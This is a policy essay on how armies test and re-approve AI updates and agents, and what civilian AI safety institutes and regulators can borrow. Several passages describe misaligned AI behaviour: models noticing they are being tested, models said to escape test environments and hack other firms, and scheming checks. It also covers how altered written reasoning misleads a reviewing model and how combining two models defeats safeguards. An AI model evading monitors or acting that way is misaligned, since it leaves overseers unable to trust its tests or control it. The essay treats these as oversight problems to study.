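The Ministry of Defence requires users to monitor the operating environment as well as the AI's performance. Monitoring the environment can give a much earlier warning. Suppose analysts use a detector to find vehicles in footage and check its performance every week. When the first snow falls, the latest check covers only bare ground. But snow is outside the detector's approved operating conditions, so the analysts stop relying on it over snow-covered ground and watch that footage themselves, without waiting for evidence that it is missing vehicles.

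It makes more sense for the army to keep the snow restriction and send the supplier snow footage for retraining than to re-test the same version over snow. In the earlier trial, that version found 86 percent of vehicles in snow, with a likely range of 82 to 90 percent, against a requirement of 85 percent. If 86 percent is the true rate, the army would need about 4,600 independent sightings to bring the bottom of the range up to the requirement, and the snow would probably melt before it could collect that many.

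### When the supplier ships a new version

A month later the supplier delivers a retrained detector. British policy requires testers to check old behaviours as well as new ones, because a model can lose an ability while it learns another, which engineers call catastrophic forgetting. The testers run both versions on the same 300 sightings in each condition:

| Conditions in open country | Old version | New version |
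|---|---|---|
| Snow, daylight | 86% | 95% |
| Bare ground, daylight | 91% | 91% |
| Bare ground, dusk | 88% | 82% |

The new version has a higher average than the old one but no longer meets the requirement at dusk. In that light, it missed 27 vehicles that the old version found and found only 9 that the old version missed. If the two versions were equally good, a split this uneven would occur by chance less than 1 percent of the time. The army can use the new version by day, including over snow, and keep the old one for dusk until the supplier fixes the fault.

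Few armies could repeat every flight and user trial for each update. CSIS cites a 2025 warning from the European Defence Agency that military AI needs updates faster than a full qualification cycle allows. CSIS proposes a faster re-approval route in Britain for routine updates, such as retraining on fresh data from the same operating conditions. Material changes, such as a new model design, new operating conditions or a different level of risk, would still go through the full process. The Defence AI Centre would publish the criteria, and each programme's technical and assurance authority would decide whether an update met them.

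For the vehicle detector, the army might sort changes like this:

| Change | Type | Re-test |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining on new footage from approved conditions | Routine | Both versions on the army's stored images |
| New computer or operating system on the drone | Material if substantive | Detector on the flying drone |
| Lower alarm threshold | Material | Stored images, then a trial with analysts |
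| Use over snow | Material | New flights over snow |
| Use for choosing targets instead of a first look | Material | New risk rating and full evaluation |

Even a routine update needs a test. Retraining on more daylight footage, for example, could damage performance at dusk, and nobody can tell that from the supplier's description. Whether an update is labelled routine or material should decide only how large its first test is. If a routine update fails that test, the army should treat it as material.

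CSIS also wants contracts to list what triggers a decision on retraining: signs of drift, incident reports from operators, a significant change in the operational environment, or a change in defence policy. The Responsible AI Senior Officer would decide on routine retraining and send material changes up the approval chain. This makes clear who is responsible for each decision, though these officers would need testers to advise them.

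### Who can switch it off

An analyst who sees the detector miss a convoy should report the time, the version, the footage and what happened next. One report can justify a re-test. But the number of reports is a poor measure of the error rate, since busy units may stop filing them.

The British rule that users must withdraw a misbehaving system doesn't specify who gives the order. For the detector, any analyst could be free to ignore it, the drone unit's commander could suspend it in that unit, and a named officer outside the drone units could suspend it everywhere. Restoring it should require new test evidence and the outside officer's agreement, because a commander short of analysts may otherwise switch it back on the next day.

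An army does not always have to withdraw a system as soon as it falls below the requirement. In the earlier trial, analysts found 74 of 100 vehicles alone and 82 with the detector. If they later find only 78 with it, they would still find four fewer in every hundred without it, so the army might keep it while engineers look for the fault. If they find only 70, the detector is making them worse, and the army should switch it off that day. If a tool helps choose people to attack, the army should suspend it before investigating, because a mistake can kill someone.

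The army can suspend the detector only if its analysts can still work without it. The Ministry of Defence wants training to include scenarios in which users must go back to their earlier way of working. One shift a month without the detector would keep analysts in practice and supply footage for the weekly check.

Operators in the Scarlet Dragon exercises switched off Maven's algorithms quickly and informally. The Pentagon formally ordered the removal of Claude, but because of a contract dispute rather than a test result. Neither of these American cases is an example of a military formally suspending a fielded system because it failed a re-test.

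### Thirty days from release to use

British policy tells users to monitor performance "at an appropriate rate" and sets no deadline for adopting new versions. By contrast, in the American AI strategy of January 2026, the Department of War (2026), as the Pentagon now calls itself, told its central AI office to arrange deliveries so that the forces can have the latest commercial models within 30 days of public release. Meeting this schedule is to be a primary criterion for buying models. The strategy also lists testing and certification among the "blockers" to remove, and creates a monthly board that can waive any requirement not set by law.

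Hegseth argues that AI is a race and that "the risks of not moving fast enough outweigh the risks of imperfect alignment". Delay does carry risks, since a new model may fix dangerous faults in the old one, but only testing can show whether it has fixed them or added others.

American rules also require monitoring. Under the Pentagon's manual on operational testing, quoted in *The AI Acquisition Nexus* (Courtney, 2026), programme managers need a way to detect and respond to changes in performance after deployment. Courtney, a US Navy lieutenant, points out that the strategy's monthly reports focus on new capabilities rather than fielded ones whose performance drifts. Even before the strategy, three of GAO's ten respondents did not know whether anyone would monitor their system's outputs.

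Security approval alone can use up the 30 days. Courtney puts it at three to six months or longer in all three services, and proposes faster routes that depend on risk. Office tools such as chatbots would get an automated 72-hour check, and mission-support tools such as intelligence aids a 15-day review. Weapons and targeting systems would still go through full evaluation. Suppose that installing a model takes five days, and that writing up the results and making a decision takes three more:

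| Security approval | Days left for testing |
|---|---|
| Current process, 90 to 180 days | None |
| Proposed review for mission-support tools, 15 days | 7 |
| Proposed check for office tools, 3 days | 19 |

If an intelligence aid and an office chatbot have the same deadline, testers have less time for the intelligence aid, because the riskier tool spends longer in security review. In the earlier staffing example, a re-test took 3 person-weeks and a first evaluation took 10. To finish in seven days, the ministry would need three testers for the re-test or ten for the first evaluation, and the work would have to divide evenly among them. A week is enough to run a test harness and grade a few hundred answers, but too short to learn whether users stop checking the model's output once they get used to it.

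The Pentagon could gain time by testing a model during its security review, which would leave up to 22 days for either kind of tool. Because the 30 days start at public release, the Pentagon could also ask suppliers for copies before then, as Britain's AI Security Institute has done.

ChatGPT took much longer than 30 days to reach GenAI.mil, the Pentagon's platform for generative AI. OpenAI announced the plan on 9 February (*Bringing ChatGPT to GenAI.mil*, 2026). In June, the expected date was early July (Kelley and Konkel, *OpenAI’s ChatGPT to debut on GenAI.mil in ‘early July’*, 2026). ChatGPT joined on 31 August, together with Grok (Vincent, *Grok and ChatGPT join Gemini in Pentagon’s enterprise genAI portal*, 2026). That was 203 days after OpenAI's announcement and followed months of security testing (Tucker, *The US military gets its own ChatGPT today*, 2026).

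The comparison is rough because the 203 days were for a new supplier's first product on the platform, not an update. Courtney suggests the Pentagon could approve the platform once instead of approving each model. That would save time on security, but a secure platform can host a model that invents enemy units, so somebody would still have to test each model's answers.

Under the strategy, the Pentagon is also to decide which systems to fund or retire mainly by measuring how much people use them and how they affect missions. The central AI office is to establish those measures. Usage is a poor guide because analysts can like and use a detector that misses more vehicles than the last version. Measuring mission effects could correct for this if the office counts missed vehicles and wrong answers.

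### Agents that change without an update

The army can sort a detector's updates because somebody has to make them. An AI agent with a memory can change its behaviour while its version number stays the same. In their August 2026 study, Richard and colleagues examined what this does to testing in command and control, the work of directing forces. They took 240 test practices from 26 documents, mostly American, British and NATO, and looked for what each practice takes for granted. They also interviewed about a dozen experts in testing, procurement, advanced AI and military policy. The study lists eight assumptions:

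| What testers assume | How an agent can break the assumption |
|---|---|
| They can group similar actions and test a sample | Moving a repair unit and moving the unit that protects the main attack are both "reassign a unit" |
| They know what inputs the system will receive | The agent chooses its own sources as it works |
| The system's connections stay fixed | It gains tools, databases or further agents after approval |
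| Repeated trials are comparable | A small early difference changes every later step, so two staffs get different plans for the same problem |
| Evidence stays valid until somebody announces a change | The agent's memory grows and alters its behaviour |
| The goal stays fixed | It reorders priorities, and the commander can't tell whether it has adapted sensibly or misunderstood the order |
| Tests of the parts predict the whole | Agents for supply, strikes and intelligence each make a sound plan, but assume different troop positions |
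| A person can supervise the system | It makes recommendations faster than an officer can check them |

Small drops in reliability matter more on long tasks. Suppose a planning task has 20 steps and the agent gets each one right 99 percent of the time. If errors are independent, it will complete the whole task correctly about 82 percent of the time (0.99^20). If reliability per step slips to 98 percent, that falls to about 67 percent. A tester who checks only single steps would see a one-point drop, even though the success rate the commander sees for the whole task has fallen by 15 points.

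Real errors are often related. One bad map may spoil several steps of the same task and leave other tasks untouched, so more than 82 percent of tasks could be error-free at the same average reliability. Testers therefore have to run whole tasks many times to learn the true figure.

### Narrower claims that evidence could support

Richard and colleagues conclude that the public record doesn't support a broad claim such as "this agent is reliable". They propose ten narrower claims and suggest ways to gather evidence for each:

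| Claim | Possible evidence |
|---|---|
| The agent is fit for one stated role in stated conditions | Scenarios sampled from those conditions |
| Testers can recognise a bad plan even when the final answer looks good | A review of each step |
| Software checks dangerous actions before the agent takes them | Attempts to break the rules |
| Testers can tell a real change from normal variation | Many runs with the same settings and starting memory |
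| They can find what caused a change and judge whether it was justified | Replays of a recorded run, and runs with altered memories |
| A correction reaches every affected memory in time | A planted error that testers then correct |
| Testers know how a team of agents differs from its members | Tests of the whole team in several arrangements |
| They can observe and test the messages between agents | Deliberately distorted messages |
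| They can trace a failure and know how errors spread | Planted faults |
| They can detect abilities or goals that appear only in the team | Monitoring in tests and in use |

The study's summary lists the first four as claims that evidence could support once the methods mature. The third looks especially useful because a separate program can enforce a rule whatever the agent has learned. For example, an army might require an officer's approval before an agent moves any unit within 24 hours of an attack. It would be much harder to write a rule against misunderstanding the commander's intent.

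When a language model reviews an agent's work step by step, the agent's written reasoning can mislead it. In one experiment the study cites, researchers changed an agent's written reasoning but not its actions, and the reviewing model's false positives rose by up to 90 percent. Richard and colleagues would use such models to pick out cases for closer review, not to certify an agent.

In one experiment, an attacker got unsafe output from two models less than 3 percent of the time when attacking each one alone, but 43 percent of the time by combining them. The models weren't part of a military system, but the result shows why an army should test a team of AI agents again after adding a new one, even if it had already approved both the team and the new agent.

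The study has important limits. Richard and colleagues worked from public documents, so secret programmes may already have better methods. They inferred from agents' properties how agents weaken the assumptions, and did not test any agents. They found their interviewees through personal contacts. Many of the methods they suggest come from early papers, and nobody has tried them in command and control. They also barely assess human supervision, which militaries often promise as a safeguard. Di Cooke, one of the six authors, also wrote the CSIS brief, so the two documents are not independent support for re-approval rules.

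### Evidence with an expiry date

If testers can't show that an agent will behave next month as it does today, the approval can state when their evidence runs out. Richard and colleagues argue that fielding an agent becomes a continuing decision, with an owner for each remaining uncertainty and conditions that end the evidence's validity. For a planning agent, the approval might expire when any of these happens:

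- 90 days have passed;
- the supplier changes the underlying model, or anyone adds a tool, a data source or another agent;
- results on a fixed set of weekly tasks leave the range recorded at approval;
- officers start rejecting far more recommendations than before, or almost none.

The last condition covers both a rise and a fall in rejections. A rise may mean that the agent has become worse, while a fall to almost none may mean that officers have stopped checking. When the approval expires, the agent could go back to drafting plans, without permission to issue orders, until the named owner accepts new evidence.

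The study describes several ways to renew an approval without repeating every test. Engineers can freeze the parts of the agent that act and let only its memory change. Officials can approve a limited range of future changes in advance, as the US Food and Drug Administration does for some medical devices. Testers can also keep a frozen copy of the approved agent, give it some of the same live inputs as the fielded one, and compare the two agents' results.

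When a fielded agent behaves differently from the copy that passed the tests, an officer has to look at why, because either could be right. The fielded agent may route a convoy differently because it remembers that a bridge is gone, or because it has stored a false report. Wiping its memory would restore the tested version, but would also delete anything it had correctly learned, such as the loss of the bridge.

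Richard and colleagues leave open how much change should lead to a re-test, a return to an earlier version or permanent withdrawal. An army could start with short expiry periods and lengthen them only for agents that keep passing their re-tests.

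## What carries over to civilian AI safety institutes and regulators

An army that distrusts an update to its vehicle-detection software can keep the old version, refuse to pay, or have its analysts watch the video without the software. Britain's AI Security Institute has none of these options when it tests a new model from Anthropic or OpenAI, because it isn't buying the model and the company decides whether to release it. After release, millions of people may use the model for purposes that nobody specified in advance.

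An army can approve a detector for open country in daylight and forbid every other use, so it needs little evidence about anything else. Nobody can restrict a chatbot this way, and its rare failures add up. If people send a model 100 million requests a day and it gives dangerous help with one in a million, it does so 100 times a day. To show with 95 percent confidence that the failure rate is below one in a million, testers would need about 3 million requests without a failure, and the result would hold only for the mix of requests they had chosen. Institutes therefore spend much of their time on the harm a determined person could do with a model, while an army mostly wants to know how reliably a system does one job.

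| | Military buyer | Safety institute | Regulator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who chooses the use | The army | Anyone who gets the model | Anyone who gets the model, within the law |
| How it gets access | By contract | By agreement with the developer | By legal demand |
| What it can do about a bad result | Refuse to pay, or stop using the system | Warn the developer and ministers, or publish | Fine the developer, or restrict the model |

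Many civilian departments buy AI, as the army does. Brookings' *Assessing the state of AI adoption across the federal government* (2026) counted more than 3,600 uses of AI at 41 American agencies in 2025, from medical services to law enforcement. Where agencies explained how a deployed system was developed, contractors had taken part in 72 percent of cases. A benefits office that buys a fraud detector could copy almost everything in the army's contract, including the right to re-test.

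These agencies also share some of the military's weaknesses. They labelled 445 uses "high-impact" and were supposed to report on testing, monitoring and appeals for each. Some of that information was missing for more than 85 percent of the deployed uses. The office that wants a system makes the first judgement of its risk, as in the British army. Brookings found 32 uses that agencies had flagged under the Biden administration's rules but no longer flagged in 2025. Nine of them were in law enforcement at the Justice Department. For more than half of the 32, the agency's reason was that the AI was not "the principal basis" for a decision. An outsider can hardly check this reason, since an official who accepts nearly every alert still counts as the person deciding.

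### The three bodies in late 2026

The American testing body has little money and no permanent head. The Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) is now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press story on ABC News, puts its budget at $10 million a year, about an eighth of its British counterpart's. If one tester costs $250,000 a year with overheads, which is a guess, that would pay for 40 testers and leave nothing for computers. CAISSI got a new director in April, who lost the job within days. The next one resigned after a few months, and the head of CAISSI's parent institute has filled in since.

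CAISI depends on companies' consent to test their models. On 5 May it announced agreements with Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI to evaluate their models before release (Carvao, *Pre-Deployment AI Evaluation Moves From China's Model To Washington*, 2026). The White House finalised a voluntary framework for such tests in August but had not published it by 10 September (CBS News, *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden*, 2026). Companies therefore knew more than the public about what the government had asked of them.

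At the end of September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed a "Joint Commitment on Frontier Responsibilities" with President Trump. It centres on independent audits and internal controls, according to Duball's *White House, major AI developers reach 'morally binding' safety commitments*. The companies are due to hire external safety auditors by 31 December and have January dates for control standards and board reviews, according to Stan (2026) in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. In early November, the administration had not said how it would check that the companies met their commitments.

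The British institute, part of the civilian science department, has no legal power to demand a model either, but it has tested several before release. It can also pay more than most of the civil service. In 2025 it advertised its most senior technical posts at up to £145,000, more than half of it as a special allowance on top of the ordinary salary. By then it had over 100 technical staff.

The EU's AI Act of 2024 lets the European Commission, acting through its AI Office, demand documents from any firm that offers a general-purpose model in Europe. If the documents don't settle the matter, the Commission can evaluate the model itself, with access to the source code if necessary. It can tell the firm to restrict, withdraw or recall the model, and fine it up to 3 percent of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. These enforcement powers took effect only in August 2026, so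 there is little experience to judge them by. The office had more than 125 staff in 2025, including lawyers, economists and policy specialists as well as technologists. The act doesn't cover AI built solely for military use.

### The bills before the US Congress

*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) compares American lawmakers' three serious proposals for regulating the most advanced models, none of which is law yet. Under each, a new regulator in the Commerce Department would set up evaluations, and the government could block dangerous models.

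| | SAFE AI Act | MONITOR Act | FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sponsors | Two House Democrats and a Republican | One Senate Democrat | One House Democrat |
| Who tests | Government evaluators inside the companies | Independent verification organisations | Independent verification organisations |
| What a model needs | To meet safety standards set by government | Approval before release | No binding federal safety standard |

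FRONTIER grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader June draft by Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan. Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *GAAIA discussion draft section by section* summarizes that draft, which also covers matters such as higher fines for fraud committed with AI. Obernolte and Trahan introduced the first version of FRONTIER together, and it required independent audits and transparency reports, according to Washington Examiner's *Bipartisan AI oversight bill introduced in House*. Obernolte has not formally joined the revised version.

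The SAFE AI Act is the most ambitious proposal. Targeted News Service carried its sponsors' announcement of the draft text on 2 December. Government evaluators would test models before companies released them or used them internally. CAISI (the draft still uses this name for the centre) could require a company to keep to limits on how fast its models' capabilities grow. Rep. Sara Jacobs calls the proposal "a floor – not a ceiling" in her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), meaning that states would be free to adopt stronger rules.

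An older Senate proposal would give the work to the Energy Department instead. Biometric Update's *Bill before Congress would push federal oversight into frontier AI* reports that Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal wanted the department to run mandatory tests on any model above a set amount of computing power. The department runs the American nuclear weapons laboratories, so it has secure computers and people used to secret work. The Commerce Department has fewer of both, but its centre has already tested commercial models.

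Hashim and colleagues complain that most of the SAFE AI Act would not take effect until 18 months after it passed. If Congress passed it in June 2027, the evaluators would begin work in December 2028, several generations of models from now. But the regulator may need much of that time to develop evaluation methods. The Institute for Security and Technology's *MARKUP Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines OpenAI's blueprint for a federal framework and objects that its main requirements, including severe-risk evaluations and third-party audits, depend on methods "that do not yet exist". Congress can set a deadline for passing a test that nobody knows how to write, so it would make sense to fund work on the methods now, before it agrees on the rest.

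### Tests that no developer has seen

An army withholds some of its drone footage from suppliers so that they can't train on it. An institute has the same reason to keep its test questions private, and probably a stronger one, because developers collect training data from all over the internet. It also needs its own software and secure computers, since a company that hosts the test can see every question.

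The Federation of American Scientists' *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) argues that safety claims still rely entirely on tests that companies produce themselves or buy from vendors they choose. This is close to the truth for most models and nearly every update, but "entirely" is an overstatement given the British institute's work.

An army can film the mission, but an institute has to guess at dangerous uses and build tasks that stand in for them, such as breaking into an imitation company network. If it guesses poorly, its tests will measure the wrong thing even if the questions are kept private. An institute does see models from several developers, though, so it can run the same task on all of them and learn whether a worrying result is peculiar to one company.

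Secrecy also makes the institute's own work hard to check. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration can publish exactly how it crashes a car into a wall, but a language model can be trained on the questions in a published test. It may also detect signs that it is being tested, as the British institute found with Claude Mythos 5.2. *Towards Evidence-Based Frontier AI Safety* (Federation of American Scientists, 2026) argues that people should not accept AI's high-stakes outputs entirely on "institutional faith", and the same applies to an institute's verdicts. The military practice carries over well if the institute also publishes its methods and scores, retires and publishes some questions each year, and lets a partner in another country rerun a sample of the rest.

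### Posts and reporting lines

DOT&E lost two-thirds of its civilian posts even though a statute protected its director, and CAISI doesn't yet have a statute. In June, the House science committee advanced a bill that would establish the centre in law, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). That would make the centre harder to abolish, but DOT&E's case suggests the bill should also give it a separate budget line, a minimum number of technical posts, and a director who can't be removed unless Congress is given reasons.

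CAISSI's reporting line has been moving towards the White House this year. Around April, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and national cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage the agency. In October, the administration was planning to move three of the agency's senior officials to the White House to report to Kratsios and Cairncross. This account comes from The Information, as summarised in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

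Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the centre's findings to suit the technology industry. Others thought being closer to the President could bring the centre more prominence and perhaps more money. Both may be right. The Pentagon's central AI office lost standing when it moved down the hierarchy. But Kratsios's office also helped write the 2025 plan to speed up AI adoption, so he has a reason to prefer favourable findings.

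The best evidence will be what CAISSI publishes. By August it had stopped releasing its reports on how safely AI systems performed, and members of Congress began asking why. That was after the two officials joined its management but before the planned move of staff, so the timing is consistent with the critics' fears but doesn't prove them. CAISSI may also be finishing fewer reports because it keeps losing directors.

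The law protected the DOT&E director's findings but left the decision to a politician. This design addresses most of a fair democratic objection, which is that unelected evaluators whom nobody can remove might be too cautious and keep useful medicine or software from millions of people.

Another part of the 2026 defence act shows how to make such a decision visible. When the Pentagon waives its review of an autonomous weapon, it must send the defence committees an unclassified notice within 30 days, giving the reasons and the waiver's expected duration (Basumallik, Jumper and Arnold, *The NDAA*, 2026). A Commerce Secretary who lets a model go ahead against the evaluators' advice could face the same duty, and the notice should preferably be published, since the public will be using the model.

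### Access agreed before it is needed

After signing its contract, FEMA found that it couldn't make the supplier test a tool. An institute without legal powers takes a similar risk with every model. Companies have so far had reasons to cooperate, including free expert testing and goodwill in Washington and London, but the most worrying test result would give them a reason to stop. In a September letter to Senate leaders, which ARI (2026) published, consumer, civic and AI safety groups wrote that voluntary commitments "reach only as far as tech companies will allow them to".

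The case against compulsion is that it may produce less information. A company that trusts an institute may let its staff try an unfinished model, ask its engineers about odd results and see what failed in training. Faced with a legal demand, its lawyers may hand over exactly what the statute lists. So a law should set a minimum and leave room for closer cooperation above it. For a serious test, the minimum would include:

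- the model some weeks before release, with and without its safety filters;
- the full text of its reasoning;
- enough computing time to run thousands of attempts;
- notice of later changes.

Military contracts don't show how to oversee models that a company uses but never sells, because an army tests what the supplier delivers. An AI developer may run a stronger model internally for months to write code and direct other agents, and some recent incidents happened in that setting. Jacobs complained that companies' models "break out of test environments and hack other companies' systems". Evaluators who first get access at release are too late to address this risk. The SAFE AI Act's tests before internal use would cover it, and the need for such tests is probably the best argument for placing evaluators inside the companies.

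### Testers who come from the companies

Most people who understand the newest models have worked for the firms that make them, and some still own shares. Armies have the same conflict of interest with secondees and contracted testers. An army with a single supplier has nothing that a secondee from that supplier can test, but an institute that receives models from six companies can have an engineer from one spend a year testing the other five companies' models. An institute could also require new staff to sell their shares and to agree that, for some months after leaving, they won't join a developer they have just tested. If these rules are too strict, though, it will mostly recruit people who have never trained a large model.

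Civilian agencies start with little AI expertise. Brookings found more than 56,000 technical job listings in the American government since 2016, of which just over 1,600, or nearly 3 percent, mentioned AI skills. Between the start of 2025 and the study's publication in April 2026, agencies advertised only 160 full-time jobs that explicitly required them. Many of the AI specialists hired under President Biden were still on probation when the job cuts of 2025 began, which made them easy to dismiss. The government now offers two-year posts to people from industry. Brookings supports such schemes but also wants permanent experts, since agencies need staff who remember how earlier tests worked.

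The external auditors due by 31 December are another source of testers. They resemble the 79 firms on the Pentagon's list, where the unit that wanted a system could choose and pay its tester, except that here the developer will choose and pay. An auditor that finds serious faults might lose one of only a few clients. The Federation of American Scientists proposes a clearinghouse that would accredit evaluators and fund them independently. Developers could, for example, pay a fee into a common pool, and the clearinghouse would assign the auditor. MONITOR and FRONTIER would both need something like this, because they rely on outside organisations to run the tests.

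The SAFE AI Act's government evaluators would not depend on a developer for their next contract, but they would share offices with the people they inspect and might hope to join them at three times the salary. Maven's project chief both ran the project and monitored its contractors, which shows how close involvement can bring both expertise and a conflict of interest. Rotating evaluators between companies every year or two would help, as would having a second team elsewhere repeat some of their tests.

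### Approvals that run out

An army could let its approval of a planning agent lapse after 90 days, or as soon as somebody gives the agent a new tool. AI safety institutes don't approve systems, but a report could similarly state when readers should stop relying on its results, and list the model version, tools and safeguards that the institute tested.

CAISSI probably can't afford enough testers to keep that evidence up to date. Suppose six companies each release four important models a year and withdraw each model after a year. If a first evaluation takes 30 person-weeks and a quarterly re-test takes 10, the centre would need 24 × 30 = 720 person-weeks a year for first evaluations and 24 × 4 × 10 = 960 for re-tests. At 40 working weeks per tester, that is 42 testers. Based on the earlier guess about costs, their pay alone would slightly exceed the centre's whole budget.

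Enforcing expiry dates is a harder problem for a regulator than money. When an approval for a military planning agent expires, the army can restrict what the agent does. If a licence expired for a model that hospitals, banks and schools use every day, switching it off might do more harm than the fault the regulator was worried about. Because everybody would know this, the regulator might renew licences by habit, and the expiry date would have no effect.

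Regulators can threaten smaller consequences more credibly. When the evidence expires, the regulator could bar the developer from giving the model new tools or letting it act with less supervision, while existing customers keep what they have. A MONITOR licence could work this way if it covered a specified version of a model with specified tools. Evaluations also need to be arranged quickly because, as Basumallik and colleagues point out, new frontier models come out many times a year. If arranging an evaluation takes longer than the model stays in use, the results will come too late to inform decisions about its use.

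### The power to stop a model

British soldiers must withdraw an AI system that behaves outside acceptable bounds. Nobody in a civilian institute has the authority to withdraw a system, and until August 2026 no regulator in Europe could use that authority against a general-purpose model.

The United States has already tried to restrict an AI model without a law designed for that. The Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Fable because of a vulnerability whose seriousness is disputed. LawAI, a legal think tank, takes no firm view on whether the controls were wise, but it objects that the government was apparently caught by surprise, used powers not designed for frontier AI, and gave the company no due process. It wants Congress to legislate before the next emergency.

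A Commerce Secretary with a broad right to halt AI models could threaten any developer that annoyed the President. In Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, one federal court found that the government had unlawfully punished the company, though an appeals court sided with the Pentagon under a different law. The right to halt models should therefore be narrow. The law could require the Secretary to name the danger, attach the evaluators' findings, and hear the company's reply within a week. The order could lapse after perhaps 30 days unless a court extends it.

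The SAFE AI Act would let the Secretary issue emergency orders almost at once, but most of its other measures would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the government could stop a model but might have few staff able to judge whether it should. It would be odd for an army to give an officer the power to ground helicopters 18 months before hiring anyone who could inspect them. CAISSI could provide part of the missing expertise if Congress funded it immediately.

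Some AI systems also cannot be stopped after release. An army can remove a detector from its own drones, and a developer can switch off a model that runs on its own computers. But if the developer has published the model's weights, copies exist on thousands of machines and no order can recall them. For those models, only a decision made before release does much good.

### Sharing testers with the armed forces

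Civilian and military evaluators already work together. In November 2024, CAISI's predecessor set up a task force on national-security testing that included the Pentagon's central AI office. *US to evaluate upcoming models*, a news item from the education company DeepLearning.AI, reports that American officials announced a multi-agency task force in May 2026 to assess national-security risks before models are released. When Britain renamed its AI safety institute in February 2025, the government said the institute would work with the defence laboratory Dstl.

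The American AI Action Plan of July 2025 also directed the Pentagon, CAISI, CAISI's parent institute and the office that coordinates the intelligence agencies to work together on refining the Pentagon's Responsible AI frameworks and writing an assurance standard for intelligence agencies. Apollo Research's *Seven Provisions in the National Defense Authorization Act* (2025) links this work to the assessment team that Congress later ordered in that act. The act also allows outside organisations to host new defence AI institutes, which would build test beds for trying systems before deployment. It orders the National Security Agency to look for weaknesses in advanced AI that foreign states could exploit.

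The main argument for sharing is that there are too few good testers. CAISI and the Pentagon's understaffed Responsible AI team both need secure computers, software that runs many models in the same way, and people who can attack a model. *The UK's defence AI sovereignty gap is assurance* (2026), a guest article on the website of the trade body techUK, describes the Defence AI Centre, Dstl and the AI Security Institute as fragmented and short of resources, with more than 400 AI initiatives under way in the Ministry of Defence. The article exaggerates when it argues that the Pentagon had no independent way to evaluate Claude, because the court record shows that the Pentagon and cloud companies tested each version. It is more convincing about Britain, where three small bodies probably can't each staff a full team.

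Apollo Research proposes that the Pentagon adopt methods from civilian testers, who have learned to check whether a model schemes, meaning that it hides its aims from the people using it, and whether safeguards would contain it if it did. The Pentagon could run these checks within its ordinary developmental and operational tests and compare the results with failure rates written into the test plan beforehand. Apollo would benefit because testing models is its business, but setting the pass mark in advance is sound practice whoever does the testing. However, the 2026 defence act also exempted new software programmes from the test master plan, which is where Apollo wants to put the failure rates.

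Plans for oversight may also fail for lack of staff, money or time. The act set up a Pentagon steering committee to write policy on evaluating the most advanced AI, with a report due by 31 January 2027. Basumallik and colleagues found that Congress gave the committee no staff or budget of its own, and that it might meet only three or four times before the report is due. By the end of June there was no public sign that it existed. Its members come mainly from inside the Pentagon, so civilian evaluators would need an invitation to take part.

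The biggest risk for a civilian institute that works closely with an army is becoming less open. Military testers keep weaknesses secret because an enemy could use them, while civilian testers often need to publish them so that hospitals and software firms can protect themselves. If both work on the same result in a classified building, the stricter rule will usually apply. DOT&E has withdrawn its reports from its public website, and CAISSI has stopped publishing, though not because of military rules. A civilian institute could write an unclassified report on every joint test, as DOT&E must for its annual summary, and publish it by a fixed deadline.

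The other risk is that an institute loses its independence, since the armed forces are also customers of the developers it tests. A developer that lets an institute see its model's worst failures might not want the Pentagon to know about them during a price negotiation, or during a quarrel like the one over Claude. If it suspects that the institute will pass on its findings, it may show the institute less. The institute and the military could share test software, training and staff freely, and agree in writing which results may go to a buyer and when the developer will be told. The agreement should make an exception for urgent dangers to life and name the person who decides when it applies.
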